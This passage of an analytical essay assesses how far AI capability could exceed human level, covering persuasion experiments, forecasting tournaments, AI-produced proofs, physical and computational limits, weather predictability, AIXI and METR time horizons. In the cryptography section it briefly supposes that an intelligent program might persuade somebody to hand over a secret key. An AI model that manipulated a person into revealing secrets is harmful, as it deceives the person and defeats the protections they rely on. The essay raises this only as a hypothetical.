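The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly their pace and length. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits on pace and length, it also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number.

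This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, since slowness was enough to put the world's best debaters behind the AI. It also counts against their idea that skilled people are already near the limit, because the AI shifted opinions about one and a half times as far as the debaters did.

Their prediction concerned self-interest, and people sacrifice nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the prediction. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar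 study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They argued that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so such gifts reveal little about whether AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, calls the essay's predictions about persuasion and forecasting already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for persuasion, because nobody has run the test that the prediction describes.

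The size of the lead also depends on when it is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, no difference was detectable after four and a half months. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders and had agreed to chat. A doctor, a friend, or a salesman in the same room might do better than a debater.

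### Forecasting

In forecasting, AI can read far more than a person can, but people know from experience how things tend to turn out. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives examples of AI's advantage. Preseen's system has read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. It can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week.

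Many early claims that AI matched expert forecasters relied on questions about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests. In one of them, the AI's average squared error over 177 questions was 0.0934, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. But the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the AI's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI's error was 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's.

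Tournaments on future events avoid the leak. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran one from January to April 2026 in which 173 programs answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the programs did not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten best programs into one team forecast and those of the professionals into another. On its scale, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better, the program team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the program team had scored −20.03.

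The Pros won narrowly, and with only 99 questions the difference could easily be luck. Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every program. But the gap had closed faster than Metaculus expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of forecasters, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning a large contest usually takes luck as well as skill, and Telling the Future compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. Even so, these successes are hard to reconcile with the view that AI forecasters are far behind humans.

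A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test that includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

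Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes that old baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its complaint is reasonable. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while in practice they discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also suspects that programs copy the market prices they can see. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August reliably beat the market price it had received. Those 527 included the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that people are ahead either.

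Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds as worded, but only barely. AI has roughly matched trained people on short-term questions, and there is no good evidence that it meaningfully outperforms teams of trained people. The questions in these tests also cover much more than geopolitics.

It would be hard to detect a modest AI lead even if one existed. Suppose that an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The expected squared error is

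p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor mean. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an expected error of 0.21, while one who says 0.6 has 0.22. This difference is so small compared with the noise that it would take about 340 such questions for the perfect forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error, and Metaculus had 99. A tie on a test of this length could occur if both sides were near the limit or if one had a small real lead.

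The limit can also move, because p depends on what the forecaster knows. A week before an election, someone who has read every local poll may be able to give a candidate a 95% chance of winning, when a casual reader can only say 70%. If AI forecasters keep improving after they pass the best human teams, the lowest achievable error is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* rates AI more highly, as now equal to or better than the best people on standard questions, but notes that those questions leave out a lot. Policymakers often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with a strategy game, Freeciv, because researchers can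 reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real election. Forecasts over decades are even harder to test, because the outcomes won't be known for decades.

### Mathematics and tests with a maximum score

An exam, like draughts, has a best possible result. Suppose that experts get 90 of 100 questions right and an AI gets all 100. The AI has at least matched the experts on questions of this kind, but it would score 100 whether it was only slightly better than they are or could solve problems that no expert could begin. A perfect score also doesn't show that the AI is perfectly reliable on the exam's own material, because a system that fails on 3% of such questions still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

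The same difficulty affects the persuasion experiments. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to a proposal, but by 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it. Part of the reason may be that someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can move up by only 15.

Test designers can add harder questions, but only ones whose answers they know or can at least recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the process to climbing a mountain and finding that each apparent summit hides a higher one. They use the comparison to warn against reading too much into any one test, since a system may pass it without having the wider ability the designers had in mind. It is an equally good reason not to treat a full score as the upper limit of ability.

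Unsolved problems get round the need for an answer key. Nobody has to know how to prove a theorem in order to check a proof, and a correct proof of something that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove is a result beyond what people had achieved. Genewein and colleagues list several AI-produced examples from 2026:

- a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid (the forced Navier–Stokes problem);
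- hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch;
- a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculations;
- candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer.

Some of these results are better established than others. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts, and the proposed proof about quantum computers, come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This leaves little room for logical errors, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version could contain errors. The refutations are only candidates, and a correct one would be extraordinary because most computer scientists expect the hypothesis to be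 true. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for solving a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, but it won't consider an award until two years after a solution is published, and only if mathematicians have accepted it.

If even a few of these proofs hold up, AI has gone further on those problems than mathematicians had, but it is hard to say how much further. A conjecture may have stayed open because hundreds of specialists failed to resolve it, or because only three people ever worked on it. Hundreds of papers in one batch are also better evidence of volume than of depth, much as the AI persuaders won by making more claims. Recording how many experts had tried each problem, and for how long, would give a measure of the distance that exam scores cannot. If fifty specialists had sought a proof for ten years, finding it would put the AI at least 500 years of expert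 work ahead on that one question.

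## What physics, mathematics and experiment rule out

Unlike the record of past performance, physics and mathematics can sometimes show where improvement has to stop, because some of their limits apply to any machine anyone could build. The physical limits are the easiest to quantify. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how much further effective compute could rise without regulation or other human constraints.

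| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- |
| Better software | About 12 |
| Better chips | About 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | About 14 |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth and 32 with all the sun's energy. Forethought calls the note rough, and the evidence for its three parts varies greatly in quality.

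### Chips and energy

The chip figure comes from a law of physics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, which means that it erases at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, so the most that ordinary chips could ever do is

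(3 × 10^20) / 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

Forethought puts today's chips at about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. An Nvidia H100 does about 3 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, which would leave 7 orders of magnitude.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that current technology can improve about 200-fold, so only about 2 of these orders are available without a new kind of chip. Cooling the chips would lower the energy that each erasure needs, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as it saved. However, Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle use much less energy. Nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

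Forethought bases its estimate of how far chip production could grow on the energy supply. It estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It assumes that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. But a 3,000-fold increase in supply would take about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. If people were willing to give up only a hundredth of that amount, the room for growth would shrink from about 5.5 orders of magnitude to 3.5.

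The other 9 orders of magnitude come from capturing the rest of the sun's light in space. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes more than 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so chips spread that widely could run a vast number of separate minds but could not work together as one fast mind.

### The guess behind the software figure

If growth is confined to Earth, the software figure is the largest of the three, and it is also the least certain. Forethought starts by comparing the computation behind a human lifetime of learning, about 10^24 operations, with the computation used to train GPT-6, about 10^29. The GPT-6 number was a guess made before the model existed, based on the assumption that training computation would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If a computation in GPT-6 is about as useful as one in a brain, then people learn 100,000 times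 as efficiently as GPT-6, and software can improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

Software could also do better than the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution produced the brain by blind search under biological constraints. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these software gains, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Any error in the guess about GPT-6 changes the total by the same amount. If training took 10^27 operations, the gap between GPT-6 and a person is 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the midpoint of the total falls to 10 orders. The number for human learning is at least as uncertain. It amounts to about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, but Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy treated anything from 10^13 to 10^17 a second as plausible, which could move the total by 2 orders in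 either direction. The allowance for improving on the brain is a judgement, and nobody has a way to measure it.

Even exact figures would not measure capability, because the gain from more compute depends on the task. If a computer can do a task only by trying every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each additional choice doubles the work. A trillion times as much effective compute (about 2^40) would let it handle 40 more choices, and all 32 orders of magnitude would add only 106. If the task is to read medical records one by one, the same 32 orders would let it read 10^32 times as many. Most useful work lies somewhere between these extremes. How many years it would take to gain all 32 orders depends on whether recent growth can continue.

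### Intractable problems

Many tasks involve a huge number of combinations, such as checking that a circuit computes correctly or timetabling exams without clashes. The Polytechnic's *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (2021) explains that these are versions of one problem, satisfiability (SAT). To solve it, one writes the requirements as a logical formula, such as (A or B) and (not A or B), and determines whether any assignment of true or false to the letters makes the whole formula true. Making B true is enough here. A formula with 300 letters has about 10^90 possible assignments.

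SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one for every formula that has one. SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for SAT exists, which is equivalent to the conjecture that P does not equal NP.

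The conjecture concerns the hardest formulas, so it restricts AI much less than it might seem to. Programs that solve SAT look for forced moves. If a formula contains "A or B" and A is false, B has to be true, and that may force several other letters. Tricks like this let programs routinely solve industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of letters. Route planning is similar. Sixty cities allow about 7 × 10^79 round trips, yet by 2006 David Applegate and colleagues had proved which route through 85,900 points on a circuit board is the shortest.

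Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess. Even a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search far too many positions, but it can beat everyone without perfect play. Ruling out a useful ability would require a proof that even good approximations are out of reach, and such proofs are rarer. Johan Håstad found one in the 1990s for formulas made of clauses with three variables each. Setting each variable to true or false at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight possible settings of a clause's variables makes it false. Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result on every formula. An AI could still do much better on the formulas that people care about, and often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run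 it.

Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in ordinary cases too. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. If testing each value took only one bit erasure, then by Landauer's limit the sun's entire output over ten billion years could power about 4 × 10^64 tests at room temperature, enough to try one key in three trillion. So no ordinary computer will ever find such a key by trying them all, however intelligent its program is. An intelligent program might still find a flaw in the cipher, since nobody has proved that there isn't one, or persuade somebody to hand over the key.

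### Limits that turn out to be in the wrong place

Many limits on computation are conjectures, and AI systems have begun to test them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems have generated candidate refutations, including one from OpenAI. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's algorithm would solve every 3-SAT formula in less than exponential time and count its solutions. The proof assistant Lean has confirmed a slightly weaker bound, which would still refute the hypothesis.

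Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis about 25 years ago, are helping to organise an independent review of OpenAI's claim and a similar one from Anthropic. The third organiser, Ryan Williams of MIT, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated because he had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported in early November that the reviewers had not yet reached a conclusion.

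*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that a refutation would neither show that P equals NP nor provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem. An algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. For example, one that takes 2^√n steps would need 2^100, or about 10^30, steps for an input of 10,000 letters.

In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced that AI had proved limits on computation. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), both companies published proofs that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently with arithmetic. OpenAI also claimed that the work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^2.25 and that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

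The matrix result matters for the software estimate because AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps for matrices with n rows. With 10,000 rows, the new exponent would cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 1,000, but fast methods of this kind often have overheads that cancel the gain at any practical size. If both halves of the claim hold, an AI has found an improvement and proved where that line of improvement ends. Computers have checked the main claims in Lean, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by mathematicians of the proof about arithmetic expressions.

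### Undecidable questions

Some problems cannot be solved by any program, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write another program, D, that runs H on D itself. D would run forever if H's output was that D stops, and stop if H's output was that D runs forever. H would be wrong either way, so nobody could write H, no matter how intelligent they were.

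Turing's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a program will eventually stop, but particular cases can still be settled. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateurs finished settling the question for all Turing machines with five states. For some six-state machines, the question resembles famous unsolved problems in number theory. Researchers have also constructed a 748-state machine for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question, if those axioms are consistent. A superintelligence could presumably get well beyond five states, but it would need new axioms by 748 states at the latest, and it could not prove from the old axioms that the new ones were right.

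### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Turing's machines are unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about them. A chaotic system such as the atmosphere, by contrast, is hard to predict because small errors in measuring its present state grow until they make the forecast useless.

Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a fixed limit to how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If all errors grew at the same rate, there would be no such limit. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If all errors grew at that rate, every halving of the initial error would extend forecasts by five days, however small that error already was.

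A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of the largest weather systems to those systems themselves. Suppose also that each step between smaller sizes takes 63% as long as the step above it, which is what a standard theory of turbulence implies. An error that begins in the tiniest features then ruins the whole forecast after

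5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Better instruments can remove the shortest steps from this sum, but those steps add almost nothing, so the forecast fails after about two weeks no matter how precise the measurements are.

The true number may be somewhat higher. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) notes that Lorenz's model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. It cites detailed simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

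Their own experiment went much further. They used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error. After many rounds, the error at ten days was 86% smaller on average. In 61 of the forecasts, which they adjusted over 32 days, the predictions stayed accurate enough for practical use until day 27.5 and still had some skill at day 33.

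However, the method needs the following month's weather to find the starting conditions that predict it, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find them in real time. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers put the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. GraphCast's grid squares were about 110 kilometres wide, too coarse to show the small features in Lorenz's argument. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) found that tiny errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so models of this type may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

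*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats two weeks as the limit for predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, but says slow, large-scale patterns should stay predictable for longer. On that view, an AI might one day predict a cold spell a month ahead, but not whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon that far ahead. Intelligence helps in choosing what to measure and what to predict, but it can't replace missing measurements. The same is probably true of forecasting wars and elections, although nobody knows how fast errors grow there.

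### AIXI as an upper bound

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, shows what would be left of these limits if computation were free. At each moment it does three things:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length.
2. It reduces the weight of programs that predicted its latest observation badly, and discards those that ruled it out.
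3. It works out where every possible course of action would lead under the remaining programs, and takes the one with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI tries something unfamiliar whenever the information it would gain is likely to be worth more than the reward it would give up, so it has no separate rule for when to explore.

We can calculate how little data such an agent needs. If it only has to predict a series of yes-or-no events that follow a fixed rule, and it always gives the answer with more weight behind it, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the shortest program for the true rule is K bits long, that program starts with a weight of 2^−K and never loses it, so the agent can make at most K mistakes. For a rule of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 typed characters, it will be wrong at most 1,000 times, even if the series never ends.

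AIXI has the highest average score, but a specialised program may beat it on a particular task. Genewein and colleagues expect the specialist to fall behind only as the range of tasks widens. AIXI also has to learn what its environment is like by acting in it, as people do.

Nobody can build AIXI, because the programs it must consider include some that never stop, and by Turing's theorem no method can always identify them. A version limited to programs up to a certain length is possible, but each extra bit of length doubles the work. At 100 bits, enough for about a dozen typed characters, it would have to consider roughly 10^30 programs before each decision, so practical systems have to find good programs without trying them all.

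Some researchers think that training large language models roughly approximates AIXI's way of predicting. Genewein and colleagues think this suggests that present methods could advance AI a long way, although they call the argument incomplete. Even so, the theory doesn't show how far below AIXI people are.

### Waiting for experiments

Real AI systems need evidence just as AIXI does, and they have to wait for it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses this in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more would get done if intelligence increased while everything else stayed the same. In particle physics, more intelligence may help very little, because theorists already have more theories than their accelerators can test. In biology, researchers have to wait for cells and animals to grow and for patients to get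 better.

Suppose that researchers spend a share w of their time waiting for experiments and the rest thinking, and that AI does the thinking s times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

| Time spent waiting | Speedup if thinking is 1,000 times as fast | Speedup if thinking takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2% | 48 | 50 |
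| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |

Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That tenfold speedup is what we would see if about 10% of research time went to waiting that AI can't shorten. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast would make progress 50 times as fast, which implies that waiting takes up about 2% of their time. The two guesses are compatible because AI research involves less waiting for living cells.

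The waiting time is fixed in the formula, but intelligence can reduce it. A better scientist chooses experiments that settle more questions, runs them side by side or replaces them with calculation. AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein structure that might have taken a laboratory months to determine. It can do this only because it was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Amodei thinks intelligence will overcome more and more of these obstacles over time, but not all. Researchers need 40 years to find out whether a drug taken at 40 prevents dementia at 80, unless they discover an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

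These delays affect how fast capability rises more than how far it can rise. They would lower the final level only where nobody can ever perform the necessary experiment. This may be true of direct tests of some theories of gravity, which would need a particle accelerator of astronomical size.

### The abstraction barrier

More data of the usual kind might also not be enough for AI to form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind suggests that systems trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that somebody who experiences the world must first connect those symbols to it. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the "abstraction barrier". They consider it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science, could reason its way to general relativity.

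The example is a little unfair, because no person of that time could have done it either. It took more than 200 years, and many new concepts and experiments, to get from Newton to general relativity. A single step would be a better test. Around 1900, physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Max Planck avoided this result by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that discoveries like Planck's need more than generalising from data and deducing from rules, because his assumption did not fit the physics he started from.

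In principle, a model trained only on texts from before a discovery could settle whether AI can take such a step. Several such models now exist. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English texts published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Its makers avoided using modern AI software to read the scanned pages because it can insert present-day facts into old text. Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1930 does not reliably remove its information about later events.

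A rediscovery would prove little if the answer had leaked into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check TypewriterLM and similar models for such leaks. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff date has probably seen later text. A failure to rediscover something would also be hard to interpret, because these models are small and there is much less old text than new.

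A model trained on Classical Chinese shows what being confined to old concepts might look like, but it is a weak test of whether AI is confined in this way. Asked about the internet, the model describes manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty, and it explains artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) presents these answers as fluent and completely wrong. But the model had no evidence from which to form the right concept, and a Qing official would also have had to guess what "internet" meant.

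*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a more direct experiment with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The researchers showed it pairs of theories and asked which one was a reinterpretation of the other, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's aether theory. With the real names, it was right in 87% of 60 trials. With arbitrary names, it was right in 48%, about what guessing would achieve. Relativity was the only case where accuracy held up, at 100%, because its formula is recognisable whatever letters are used.

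The obvious explanation is that familiar words let the model remember history instead of judging the theories, but they may also help in other ways, because the model also scored 83% on two cases that the researchers had constructed, where it presumably had no history to remember. A fairly small model from 2025 is a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

Recent mathematics provides better, though mixed, evidence about the leading systems. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model behind one result "did not invent something fundamentally new". Another Scientific American article describes an AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and took them slightly further.

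A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, is harder to describe this way. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had found one with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran its checker on the proof and has "full confidence" in it.

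The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter from Alpöge describing who did what. Alpöge had started to combine two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and had guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then got much further than he had. Among other things, it worked out how long a chain of constructions must be to replace a step that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge has an interest in Claude's reputation, but if his account is right, Claude did much more than recombine known methods. It did have help, since the opening idea was partly his. Root.cz describes something similar in November's results on computation, many of which share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors.

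Mathematics is the easiest field for a model to go beyond its training data, because a program can check a new idea immediately. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) suggests why checking matters. It places discoveries among the facts missing from a model's training data, and estimates how much is missing with the Good–Turing rule, which counts the facts that appear exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 observations are of facts that appear only once, roughly 20% of further observations will be of facts that have not appeared at all. A model has to guess about these, and because plausible guesses include both discoveries and falsehoods, it takes something other than plausibility to tell them apart.

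AlphaZero learned chess by playing, without any human games, and Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from it that helped four grandmasters solve difficult positions. This is good evidence that AI can form concepts people lack when it can practise under fixed rules. Genewein and colleagues think that to form such concepts about the physical world, a system would have to test its ideas against reality, which it could do only as fast as experiments run. They add that the barrier to forming new concepts might keep a single AI near human level without holding back a large group of AIs.

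### Which limit would bind first

Ord doesn't predict which of his six ceilings an improving AI would reach first, but evidence on data, chips and energy suggests a rough order.

| Ceiling | How far away it is | What could raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in the AI that starts the process | Unknown, possibly very near | A different starting design |
| Training data | Near where nobody can check answers quickly | Experiments, simulation and practice |
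| Neural networks | Unknown | A new kind of algorithm |
| Silicon chips | About 2 orders of magnitude in efficiency | A new kind of computer |
| Energy and materials | About 5 orders on Earth, 14 with the whole sun | Other stars |
| Intelligence itself | Unknown | Nothing |

The order in which these limits take effect will differ between fields. Mathematicians can generate problems and check proofs on a computer, so in mathematics the data ceiling may never matter, and the method or the chips would limit progress first. In medicine, data could hold AI back long before chips do. The middle of the table is also uncertain because we have an estimate of the limit for silicon but not for neural networks. If neural networks turn out to be close to the best possible method, silicon will limit progress before they do.

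Expanding beyond the sun's energy would be very slow. The galaxy's 200 billion or so stars would add another 11 orders of magnitude of energy, but the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across. Ord points out that growth outside the solar system would be at most cubic, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of travel time. Even a civilisation with perfect technology could therefore not sustain exponential growth there.

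Ord warns against assuming that a self-improving AI will keep improving until it reaches the last ceiling and can therefore be treated as perfectly rational or all-knowing. Even an optimal reasoner would need to do experiments, and it would lose a game of chess it started with only a king. An AI that stalls for lack of data, or because of a flaw in its original design, could be far above human level and still make mistakes that a better system would avoid. Two AIs that hit different ceilings could also end up at very different levels.

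## Extrapolating AI trends and the case against it

Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by about 23 more orders of magnitude on Earth. We need a growth rate to convert that into years, and forecasters usually assume the recent rate will continue. They use METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to measure what AI systems can do, and effective compute to measure what goes into them.

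### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit, tests what AI systems can do without help. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents seemed to fail more because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the skill for any single step. The time a task takes a human expert therefore predicts quite well whether an AI will complete it.

METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then tries the same task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each system's results:

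chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon should complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. Nor does a 50% horizon mean a coin toss on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

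In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The last three columns below extrapolate from a 16-hour horizon at each doubling time, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Period | Doubling time | To a month's work | To a year's work | To a 40-year career |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 22 months | 3.7 years | 6.6 years |
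| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 2.5 years | 4.4 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |

The wait can more than double depending on which period is used to fit the trend. The choice of tasks also matters. With METR's old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. Many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months. At any of these rates, the measure would soon stop working, because it relies on timing people, and nobody can time a person on a task that takes longer than a career.

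METR's time-horizon measure has already become hard to use. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. To locate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails, and few were left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein urged people to take the warning about noise literally.

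In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's attempt to extend its range of tasks with much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the AI systems were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

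### Epoch's Capabilities Index

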